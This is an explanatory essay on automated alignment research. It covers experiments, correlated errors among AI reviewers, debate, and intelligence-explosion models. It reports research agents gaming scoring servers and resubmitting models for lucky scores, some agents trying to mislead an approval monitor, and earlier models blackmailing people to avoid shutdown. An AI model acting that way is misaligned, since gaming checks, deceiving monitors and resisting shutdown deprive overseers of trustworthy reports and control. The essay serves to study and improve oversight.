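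Other tricks exploited the scoring server. An agent could find the correct answer to an example by submitting its predictions twice, changing only that answer, and seeing which version scored higher. Agents did this for the five examples they were least sure about. Another agent trained many copies of a model with different random settings, picked the one that happened to score highest, used it to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

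Anthropic detected and disqualified these cases. But none of the researchers had predicted the tricks, and when they tried to block them, the agents found new ones. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With looser limits, the agents used their submissions more carefully.

### Ten known failures

Weak-to-strong supervision is only one research problem. A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), covers ten kinds of misbehaviour that developers already try to train out of their models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner assigned five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, to each kind, and each agent repeated the same loop for up to 48 hours.

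1. The agent reads a shared survey of earlier research and the results so far, searches the web, and picks a method.
2. It writes a short paper that explains the method and why it should work. Nobody can edit the paper afterwards, so the agent can't change its reasons to fit the result.
3. One AI monitor rejects the method if the code uses test data or copies answers from a stronger model. Another checks that the code does what the paper describes.
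4. The agent trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and posts the result for the other agents to see.

A method's score is the share of the gap between the model's original behaviour and perfect behaviour that it closes. If a model was honest in 50% of test cases before training and 91% after, the method closed 82% of the gap. The agents had to improve results on three to five tests at once, and the study combines the scores with a geometric mean, which is lower when results are uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three tests scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If a method fails to improve results on even one test, its overall score is zero.

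The table gives the best result for each failure, from the study's first release, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*.

| Failure | What the model does | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games a measure instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says things it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
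| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request when the user disguises it | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
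| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The agents made progress on all ten failures. The table doesn't show that sycophancy is harder to fix than deception, because the failures have different tests and the agents worked on several different models.

For every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods still worked on models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. They also mostly worked in Petri, a tool in which one AI invents a situation that might lead the model to misbehave, talks to it for several turns, and then rates its behaviour. These results are much better evidence than the scores in the table, because the agents could not tailor their methods to these tests.

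### What the fixes cost

A model can look safer because it has become less useful, so the study rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. Scores for knowledge and arithmetic mostly held steady, but scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed because the check could reliably detect only a fall of more than about 11 to 13 points. The first release said that the methods preserved general capability, while the later version says they "largely" did and has a more modest title.

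The choice of tests matters too. When agents worked on only one test for prompt injection, their best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. On two other tests of the same failure, it closed 2% of the gap on one and widened the gap by 12% on the other.

Agents that worked on a single jailbreak test often raised the score by making the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The same thing happened when twelve agents spent a week trying to fix ten kinds of misbehaviour at once in a 32-billion-parameter model. The highest-scoring version got 48 out of 100, but it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check got 22. Of the 73 rejected versions, 69 refused too much.

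The researchers knew that refusing more requests is the easiest way for a model to look safe, so they measured refusals from the start. They would have missed a side effect they hadn't foreseen.

### Cheating in the August study

Chen and colleagues designed the August study to be harder to game than the April one. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions, and they never saw the test questions, so they could not work out individual answers from the score. After each run, a monitor searched the agents' full records for cheating, and Claude Opus 4.8 confirmed the cases.

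It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 records, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. One reasoned that "it's just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten cases, the agent made training data that imitated the format of a test, and in eight it tried to mislead the monitor that approved its method. Some cases involved more than one kind of cheating. Only one of the cheating entries, a lucky resubmission, reached the top three for its failure, and none became a method that the study reports.

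The real number may be higher, because the monitor relied on what the agents wrote while they worked. Anthropic says that Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal its attempts in that writing but that future models might not. Using AI to find cheating also has limits. *Aligning Autoresearch* (October 2026) introduced a test called HackBench and found that current research agents are not good enough at locating the hacks in research work.

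### The comparison with human researchers

In the August study, 28 people who had worked on AI safety for an average of two and a half years also proposed fixes. They had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. The team carried out every idea and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

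The comparison favors the agents, because they could test an idea, read the results and try something else, while the people could not test or revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities. A method has to improve results on every test to score above zero, so some of these ideas may have needed only a small fix that people would have made after seeing a result.

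The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. If all 150 methods were equally good and their scores varied only by chance, with a standard deviation of about five points, the best score would typically be about 13 points too high.

Anthropic's announcement makes the agents' lead over people look larger by comparing unlike averages. It reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on deception and people closed 20%. The 85% is an average of the agents' best methods over several runs, while the 20% is an average of all the ideas from six researchers. The agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human idea.

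A fairer test would give human researchers the same computers and let them try as many methods as they liked in 48 hours. The agents might still win, because they can run day and night and cost less. At roughly $4 an hour each, five agents can work for 48 hours for under $1,000, not counting the computers that train the models. At the $150 an hour that the study paid its human researchers, one person working on a single idea for eight hours costs $1,200. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine those methods, which is a more modest conclusion than "AI beats experts".

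The study also tested whether agents do better when given a human idea to start from. Results were about the same in the 30 runs with one and the 30 without. But all the agents had read a survey of published research, and they mostly relied on it. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique, which trains a model on its own answers from conversations where it did not give in to the user. This suggests that agents don't need an expert to tell them which known method to try first, but it doesn't show that they could have done without the human research that produced those methods.

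### Training a stronger model

In most of the August study, a strong model was fixing much weaker ones. Under Leike's plan, each generation of AI would instead have to align a more capable successor. Chen and colleagues therefore had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not invent new ways of training.

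In 60 hours, the AI tried more than 50 solutions. The best one closed 65% of the gap to perfect behaviour in the Petri tests, compared with 72% for Anthropic's released version of Opus 4.8. It used only about 2,400 training examples, made from simple templates and public datasets.

This is the most impressive result in either study, but it is easy to overstate. Sonnet 5 worked on the same ten failures that were used to calculate the final score, while Anthropic's full training also has to deal with everything outside those ten. Anthropic says the winning solution was about 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure, but that comparison doesn't account for the difference in scope. The early Opus 4.8 had also already received some alignment training.

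The two models are also close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The trial therefore shows that a model can find useful training data for a slightly stronger one. It doesn't show what would happen with a model so much more capable that Sonnet 5 could no longer tell whether the successor's behaviour was good. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement survives a lot of further training on other tasks.

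### Which alignment tasks AI can do

AI already does much of the routine work of alignment research at Anthropic. In *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay, Leike says that Claude writes almost all of the research code and can mostly run standard evaluations and training jobs by itself. It also does most of the work of reading transcripts for signs of misbehaviour, and it tests other models by trying to provoke them. In an informal poll in late 2025, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools.

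The two experiments add a more ambitious task to this list: finding a training method that improves a score. There is good evidence that agents can do this for small models and known failures, provided that they have several different tests to work towards and people check for side effects. The evidence for production models is still limited to one failure on Sonnet 4 and one promising trial on Opus 4.8.

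These are mostly tasks that an experiment can check, which Carlsmith considers the most promising kind of alignment work to automate. Leike thinks researchers can make more of the field measurable in this way, including methods for containing a model that might be trying to do harm. But he also says Anthropic has made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for much of 2025. Some of these tasks are hard to supervise because even experts can't reliably tell whether the work is right.

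Even a measurable failure can be too slow to study this way, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a project for days. On one machine, 150 three-day tests would take well over a year, compared with about three days for 150 tests of 30 minutes each.

Agents also have nothing to work towards when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has written a test for it. Wen and colleagues expect designing such tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research. People still seem important to this work. *Aligning Autoresearch* studied how people direct agents that create benchmarks, and found that humans play a pivotal role, especially in coming up with the ideas.

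## Could automated alignment research wrongly conclude that an AI is safe?

Suppose AI agents have tested a company's next model for deception and a hundred other faults, trained it until it passed, and written a thousand papers about the results. Someone still has to weigh this evidence and decide whether to release the model. There is no benchmark for that decision, and the company might learn it was wrong only after the model had done serious harm.

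Automated alignment research could make a dangerous model look safe even if every agent is trying to help. The danger is greatest when many findings rest on the same unproven assumption, because a thousand papers that agree may then provide little more evidence than one. For now, human experts can still read and check most of the important evidence. That will get harder as models improve, and nobody has yet shown that either of the main proposed remedies works for deciding whether a model is safe.

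### How the argument goes

Bowkis and colleagues start from a plan much like Leike's, in which a company's current agents and human researchers study the next model together. Their *overall safety assessment* is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely the model is to be safe to deploy. If the risk looks low enough, the company deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

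People hand over more of the work over time. At first, agents run experiments and people decide what the results mean. Later, agents also invent the tests, choose research directions and draft the safety assessment, while people act more like a funding body reviewing the work it has funded.

Bowkis and colleagues argue in four steps that this could go badly wrong.

1. The assessment has to be accurate as well as reassuring. An estimate of 1% is worse than useless if the evidence really supports 20%.
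2. An accurate assessment requires hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. Researchers have to judge how much honesty tests and experiments on weaker models reveal about a powerful one, and how far different pieces of evidence depend on each other.
3. Agents learn to make these judgements from human examples and human approval. Where people's judgement is systematically wrong, the agents' judgement will be too, and human reviewers will tend to miss the mistakes.
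4. In most sciences, later work exposes such mistakes. In alignment, a company may deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

Automated alignment research could wrongly conclude that an AI is safe in two ways. A single paper may be wrong, for example if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test. Someone may also combine correct papers into a wrong overall conclusion.

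The risk also builds up over generations of models. If each assessment has a 5% chance of approving an unsafe model, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in ten generations is about 40%. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, since an unsafe model that passed would help to assess the next one.

Automated alignment research could wrongly conclude that an AI is safe even if the AI doing the research has no bad intentions. Redwood Research suspects that today's models oversell their work mainly because training rewarded them for doing so on tasks that are hard to grade. A misaligned agent might also sabotage the research deliberately, but Bowkis and colleagues leave that danger out of their analysis.

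The second step is hard to dispute. The third is less certain, because developers might find ways to train agents without relying on flawed human approval. The fourth depends on whether dangerous faults show up first in models too weak to do much harm.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

Human alignment researchers make mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why reviewers may find an AI's mistakes harder to catch.

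*Training selects for mistakes that reviewers miss.* Suppose an agent tends to make 100 kinds of mistake, and reviewers can spot 90 of them. Training on the reviewers' approval might remove those 90 and leave the other ten. The agent's work would be much better than before, but reviewers would no longer find any mistakes in it and might wrongly conclude that there were none.

*AI makes mistakes that people wouldn't.* An agent might save a test for hidden goals in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal to the model that it was being tested. A human researcher is unlikely to do this, so a reviewer may not think to look for it. Models can also identify a text's author from very subtle clues, so a model might recognize a test from details that no reviewer would check.

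Agents that are copies of one model have the same blind spots, so they may all miss the same mistake. Human researchers are more likely to catch each other's mistakes because they have different training and often disagree. If agents also design the metrics that other agents optimize, a flaw in one metric affects all the research that uses it.

*Reviewers have too much to read.* They miss more when they hurry. They also find it harder to notice which results depend on each other as the number of papers grows, since ten papers form 45 pairs and 1,000 papers form 499,500. Even checking every pair would not be enough, because some dependencies only show up when three or more papers are compared together.

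*People may not be able to follow the argument that an AI is safe.* A method for aligning a system much smarter than people may rely on concepts nobody has thought of yet. Reviewers would then have to trust the argument without understanding it.

Some of these reasons apply more strongly today than others. Agents already share their weights and produce more than people can read. But Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can still fairly easily catch many of the errors current models make, and arguments that no expert can follow remain a future problem.

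### Ten papers that share an assumption

Suppose agents write ten papers on whether a new model is safe. Each paper has a 90% chance of concluding "safe" if the model is safe, and a 30% chance if it is unsafe. Before reading them, the company thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. All ten papers conclude that it is safe.

If the papers are independent, each one multiplies the odds that the model is safe by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Ten of them multiply the odds by 3¹⁰, or 59,049, which leaves about a 0.002% chance that the model is unsafe.

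Now suppose all ten papers rely on one assumption, such as a particular theory of how training shapes a model's character. There is a 10% chance that the theory is false, in which case every paper will conclude "safe" whatever the model is like. The chance of ten "safe" papers is then

- 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.414 if the model is safe
- 0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.100 if the model is unsafe

so the chance that the model is unsafe is 0.100 / (0.414 + 0.100), or about 19%. This is more than ten thousand times the first answer, although the papers and their conclusions are the same.

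| Chance that the shared assumption is false | Chance that the model is unsafe after ten "safe" papers |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1% | 2.7% |
| 10% | 19% |

More papers that rely on the same theory don't help. An eleventh "safe" paper raises the chance that the model is unsafe from 19% to 21%, and after 100 such papers it is back at 50%. Even a safe model should fail about ten of 100 studies, so a perfect record suggests that the studies would pass any model. One "safe" paper that doesn't rely on the theory would instead lower the chance from 19% to about 7%. The company would do better to test the theory, or to look for evidence that doesn't depend on it, than to have its agents write more of the same papers.

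Careful researchers would probably discount all AI research if they knew that some of it was bad but not which parts. This would waste the company's effort, and the company could still be misled if they discounted each paper separately. Suppose a sceptical reader assumes that an unsafe model would get a "safe" verdict from each paper 60% of the time instead of 30%. After ten "safe" verdicts, the reader still puts the chance that the model is unsafe at only 1.7%. To get the right answer, the reader has to suspect that all the papers might be wrong together.

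Investors made a similar mistake before the financial crisis of 2008. They used data from years when house prices mostly rose to estimate how often American mortgages would default together. When prices fell across the country, borrowers in many cities defaulted at the same time. In the same way, if a new model learned to influence its own training, every paper that had assumed it couldn't would become unreliable at once.

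Safety engineers in other fields draw diagrams, called Bayesian belief networks, that show which pieces of evidence depend on which assumptions. These would help with the dependencies that somebody has noticed. A company could also have an agent pick a few key papers, so there are fewer dependencies to track, but the company would then rely on the agent's judgement of which papers matter.

### Using one AI to check another

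A company might hope to catch shared mistakes by having a different model review the work. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how well this works in a simple case, where two models judge whether the same statements are true. If the models wrongly accept shares *p₁* and *p₂* of the false statements, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, the share that both accept is

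*p₁p₂* + *ρ* √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) *p₂*(1 − *p₂*))

Suppose each of two models accepts 10% of false statements. If their errors were independent, they would both accept 1% of them. With a correlation of 0.36, they would both accept 4.2%. Replacing one model with an equally accurate one from another family might lower the correlation to 0.26, which would reduce this to 3.3%. Halving both models' error rates would reduce it to 2%, even if the correlation stayed at 0.36.

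Across 15 models from five families, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the researchers used a different method to read the models' verdicts from their internal activity, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. When they used the models' written answers instead, up to 37% of the statements that both models accepted were false. That figure depends on how many false statements the test contained, so it does not predict the error rate in real research.

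Better models may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that mistakes are also more similar among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. More capable models also make fewer mistakes, so two of them may still agree on fewer false claims. But adding reviewers helps less than their number suggests. Gorbett and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kohli in which a panel of nine leading models provided only about two votes' worth of independent information.

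A reviewer can easily expose some errors that two models share by checking each model's answers for contradictions. For example, the reviewer can ask both models whether 61 is smaller than 72, and separately whether it is larger. If both models say yes to both questions, they share an error, and the reviewer can see this without knowing the right answer. But the check misses the error if both models consistently get the comparison backwards. It would also be harder to apply to a safety assessment, where few judgements have such a clear opposite.

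### Claims that are unsafe to test

Researchers often settle a disagreement by trying something and seeing what happens. Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute argues in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026) that some alignment claims are unsafe to verify this way. More direct feedback is often less safe to get. Giving a new drug to patients shows directly whether it works, but a patient may die if it fails. Testing the drug on cells in a dish is safe but may reveal little about how it affects patients.

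Capabilities researchers can often get fairly direct and fairly safe feedback. Suppose a developer wants an AI that makes money. The AI can trade with pretend money, then with real money, and eventually try to raise the value of a whole company. The financial and legal risks grow at each stage, but the developer can usually survive a failure and try again. Researchers can eventually use benchmark scores to answer even vague questions, such as whether a research idea is good.

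An alignment researcher may need to know whether a model much smarter than people would seize power if it could. Nobody can safely give it a real opportunity. The researcher can make the model believe it has one, but the model may realise the situation isn't real. Training agents to produce research that looks good to human experts is also safe in the short run, but it again relies on their flawed approval.

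How much this matters depends on how much each model differs from the last. A reader of Griffin's note replied that AI progress has been fast but continuous, with smaller gaps between releases. If that continues, dangerous tendencies may appear while models are still too weak to do much damage. *Alignment is not solved* reports on several leading models from around early 2025, most of which were willing to blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Anthropic added some training data aimed at this kind of behaviour, and since Claude Sonnet 4.5 its models have almost never shown it in tests.

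Anthropic also found that some training data had made Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests. Removing the data made the model less aware of tests and less misaligned, so developers can sometimes improve both their measurements and their models.

This is evidence that trial and error works on current models. But Leike calls aligning them alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what the models do. Many small steps can also produce a model capable of catastrophic harm, and the first assessment of such a model has to be right.

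### Carlsmith's more hopeful case

Carlsmith thinks people have "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He divides research by how people judge it. Sometimes they only have to check whether a number went up, as with many benchmarks. In what he calls normal science, they ask whether an experiment was well designed, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what else it predicts. In conceptual research, which includes philosophy and speculation about the far future, experiments and proofs can't settle disputes, so people can only think and argue.

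People have a good record of judging normal science. Biologists and physicists often disagree, but experiments and mathematics eventually resolve many of their disputes, while philosophers have disagreed about some questions for centuries. A lot of alignment research is like normal science. If an agent claims that a training method makes models more honest, other researchers can test the claim on different models.

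Carlsmith therefore expects empirical alignment research to be easier to automate safely than conceptual research, and he argues that empirical work can help with conceptual work. Agents could run huge numbers of experiments on how to supervise AI, how training for one task affects behaviour on another, and what happens inside models. People could then use the results to decide how much to trust an agent's conceptual work. Companies also have commercial reasons to solve some of these problems, since they want AI that gives good advice on business strategy and cancer research, and such advice is also hard to evaluate.

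Like Leike, he thinks people only need to evaluate an AI that is about as good as the best human alignment researchers, and that those researchers should be able to read its work.

Carlsmith accepts that a safety assessment is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He is cautiously optimistic that people can assess an AI at the level of human experts without major conceptual advances. Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes in combining the evidence are among the most likely to go unnoticed.

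Carlsmith's case is stronger for the next few models, while experts can follow the research and test most of the important claims. It is weaker if companies let agents write the assessments before people have used the experiments to get better at evaluating them. Carlsmith says the plan could also fail because the agents are secretly working against their developers or because there is too little time.

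### Training agents on easier tasks

If developers can't reliably grade a task, they can train an agent on a similar task they can grade and hope the skill carries over. Suppose they want an agent that designs experiments to reveal whether a model is honest. They could train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, since those results are already known. To predict them well, the agent may have to learn what makes models lie.

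But the agent may learn only what makes models fail the existing tests. If those tests miss some kind of dishonesty, the agent could predict every result correctly and still design experiments that miss it. Developers can't easily check whether the skill has carried over to the hard task, because they would have to grade that task, which they can't do. They would need either a theory good enough to predict how training generalises or a better way of judging the hard task.

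Some people expect that training models on more tasks that a computer can check will also make them good at fuzzy ones. Models write well, for instance, even though no computer can check whether writing is good. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people can judge writing, so developers had reliable feedback to train on. Developers lack such feedback for training models to judge how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one.

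Anthropic doesn't really know why it made so little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025. Its best guess is that the fuzzy tasks it has correct answers for don't benefit from reasoning, so its methods had little to improve.

Leike suggests working around this weakness by letting agents try many ideas, picking out the most interesting findings, and having models replicate them many times. Replication would catch results that were due to luck, but not a false assumption that every replication shares.

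### Helping people judge harder work

*Scalable oversight* means using AI to help people judge work that they could not judge alone. One approach is to divide a difficult judgement into easier parts. A person who can't evaluate a thousand-page safety assessment might still be able to check one calculation or one experiment. In another approach, called debate, two AIs argue in front of a judge. Researchers hope that one debater will point out the weakest part of the other's argument, so that the judge only has to settle that point.

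Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested a version of debate in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. A strong model answered programming problems or logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. In three of five pairings of models, the judge did better when it had the critic's response as well as the strong model's, mainly because it accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often.

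In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to repeat what the critic said without checking it. Letting the two sides reply to each other made no measurable difference in any of the pairings.

A computer can check the answers to these tasks. If a critic shows that a program fails on a particular input, the judge can confirm it, but a critic of a safety assessment may have only an opinion about whether an experiment is relevant. Elasky and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for fuzzier tasks. They also cite a 2025 study of four oversight games, in which debate did best but every method worked less well as the supervised system became stronger.

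Earlier experiments tested both people and models as judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that they found judges to be more accurate when they hear a debate than when they hear one adviser who has to defend the wrong answer half the time. This comparison favours debate, though, because a real AI adviser would usually defend the answer it thought was right.

Debate could fail if a dishonest debater splits a false argument into so many steps that the honest one can't find the step that is wrong. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a protocol with guarantees that hold even in the worst case, and proves that it is the best possible without further assumptions about the human judgements it relies on. But a correct verdict can still mislead the judge. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that debaters can choose and frame true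 evidence to influence how people interpret it. For example, a debate might correctly establish that a model passed 49 of 50 tests but leave the judge thinking that the failed test was unimportant.

Bowkis and colleagues see two unsolved problems for safety assessments. One is that some of the smaller questions will still be fuzzy, so dividing the work helps only if people can judge the parts better than the whole. The other is how to combine the answers. Debate works best for arguments like proofs, where the conclusion is right if every step is right, but a safety assessment combines probabilities that depend on each other. In the ten-paper example, debates could confirm that each paper had followed its method correctly, and the company could still arrive at 0.002% instead of 19%.

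They suggest testing possible solutions on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use AI to evaluate research that experts already know how to judge, or agents could try to predict the results of finished studies that were not in their training data. They also suggest having agents replace a large body of research with a few new studies that capture what it found. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its accuracy would show how well they summarize the research. People would then have far fewer papers to check and fewer hidden connections between them to miss.

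## Could automated AI research outpace human control?

Debates, replications and checks for shared assumptions all take time, and companies will have less of it if AI research speeds up.

Nobody knows whether automating AI research could make AI progress keep accelerating. Published estimates fall on both sides of the threshold for sustained acceleration, and they rest on limited data. But even a temporary speed-up could be dangerous, because people would have less time to fix each model's problems before the next one arrived. OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and Anthropic wants the world to have the option to pause AI development.

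### Good's argument and a simple model

In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", as Ord recounts in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

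According to METR (2026), some people use the term "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, and others only for AI development that needs no people at all. For safety, the definition matters less than whether the feedback is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating without extra staff or computers. Most current work is on software feedback, because a better program can be used immediately, while new chips depend on factories that take years to build.

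Good's "unquestionably" goes too far, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Economists often describe this with a formula for how fast technology grows:

growth rate of *A* = *R*^λ × *A*^(−β)

Here *A* is the level of AI software, such as how much work a model can do on a given computer, and *R* is the research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If a fixed number of people do the research, *R* stays the same while *A*^(−β) shrinks, so growth slows.

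Now suppose AI does all the research. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so *R* rises in proportion to *A*. The growth rate is then proportional to *A*^(λ − β), which rises only if λ is greater than β. Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the last. The table shows what happens if β is 1 and the first doubling takes six months.

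| λ | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 times as long | 10 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.87 times as long | 2.9 years |

With λ at 1.2, the model implies an infinite number of doublings in under four years. Researchers who use such models generally accept that something would stop the process first, but they disagree about how far it would get.

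The AI workforce could be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (pieces of words) a day. In one test, agents used an average of about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands of people that leading AI companies employ. This estimate assumes that an AI as good as a human expert would cost no more to run than today's models.

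### Estimates of the feedback

Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, which must be above 1 for growth to speed up. If software has improved at a steady rate, they can estimate the ratio by dividing the past growth rate of software by the past growth rate of research effort.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates that each year, on a fixed set of tasks, AI does about 2.5 times as much work per unit of computing power as the year before. The number of staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4 times a year. On a logarithmic scale, these rates are 0.92 and 0.86, a ratio of 1.07. The table compares this ratio with earlier estimates, including two for computer vision and language models from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025).

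| Basis of the estimate | Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Efficiency of recent AI models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Only the range for language models lies entirely above 1. Chan and colleagues calculate that if the ratio stayed at Ho and Whitfill's levels and nothing else slowed research, progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

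That calculation uses a λ of 1.40, which means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles progress. Ord and Tadepalli assume that λ can't exceed 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Lowering λ to 1 without changing the ratio would delay the tenfold speed-up from about 17 months to 23, so the ratio matters more than the value of λ.

The ratio itself is less certain. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting published authors, which leaves out people in neighbouring fields and anyone who doesn't publish. Computing power also grew quickly over the same years, so it may have produced some of the gains they credit to better software, which would make the ratio too high. But most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's main training, which would make the ratio too low.

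In the simple model, many mediocre researchers can also substitute for one excellent researcher. Tadepalli points out that, in such a model, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore sets the conditions that AI has to become more efficient at the research tasks it can do, and has to learn the remaining tasks quickly enough that people don't delay the rest of the research.

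Both conditions held in 49% of simulations that drew the inputs at random from plausible ranges. Tadepalli warns that this figure is not the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure, because knowing how fast AI is becoming more efficient would remove 45% of the uncertainty. AI companies could publish much better data on this than outsiders can collect.

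Another approach is to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough today. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use Epoch AI's index of general capability, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores two points more than Claude Sonnet 5. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9%. Compounded over ten points, a 9% gain makes research 2.4 times as productive, compared with four times for a 15% gain.

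By this estimate, a self-sustaining acceleration has not begun, but the feedback seems to be getting stronger. The 9% figure depends on reports of how much AI helps engineers, and such reports tend to overstate the benefit.

### The computing bottleneck

AI systems that do research need computing power both to think of ideas and to test them. If twenty million of these systems share the computers that a few thousand people use now, most of their ideas may never get a proper test. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's version of this objection, that AI research would accelerate only until computing power ran short.

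A standard formula shows how a ceiling could arise. If *C* is computing power for experiments and *L* is research labour, both relative to today, and the two carry equal weight, then

pace of progress = (½*C*^ρ + ½*L*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

A negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If *C* stays at 1 and *L* grows without limit, *L*^ρ approaches 0 and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

| ρ | Highest possible speed-up |
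|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 4 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Forethought gives a ceiling of about 30 for a ρ of −0.2. Epoch AI says nobody has a good estimate of how much AI research depends on having both labour and computing power. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show why this matters in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If labour can't replace computing power easily enough, software improvements alone produce an explosion only if they make further ideas much easier to find. But in that case, human researchers could have set one off without AI.

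The limited evidence is mixed. According to Chan and colleagues, it suggests that an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow along with the largest models. More efficient software wouldn't solve this, because it would reduce by the same proportion the computing power needed for the experiments and for the models they have to match. But if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, computing power may not be much of an obstacle. They already predict some features of large models from very small ones, and AI might find better ways to do so.

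Even without a strict ceiling, fixed computing power could keep the ratio below 1. Ho and Whitfill consider a case in which computing power accounts for two-thirds of research output and labour for one-third. Doubling the labour then raises output by only 26%, and the ratio falls to about a third, which would lower their figure for language models from 1.89 to 0.63.

A ceiling would rule out a true explosion, but it might not make the world much safer. If software improved 30 times faster than it does now, ten years of progress would take four months.

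### Slow training runs, missing skills and other limits

Training each new model also takes time. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". He compares it to the delay in microphone feedback, where the sound gets louder each round but must first travel from the speaker back to the microphone.

Ord's example is a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers double the speed of their own computers. The first doubling takes two years. The faster researchers finish the second in one year and the third in six months, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. But if no doubling can take less than three months, the pace levels off at four doublings a year, which is still a sixteenfold gain every year.

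Ord proves that growth can't reach infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, however large each improvement is. The largest training runs now take three months or more. Developers can shorten the generation time by repeatedly improving an existing model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how much progress this would allow.

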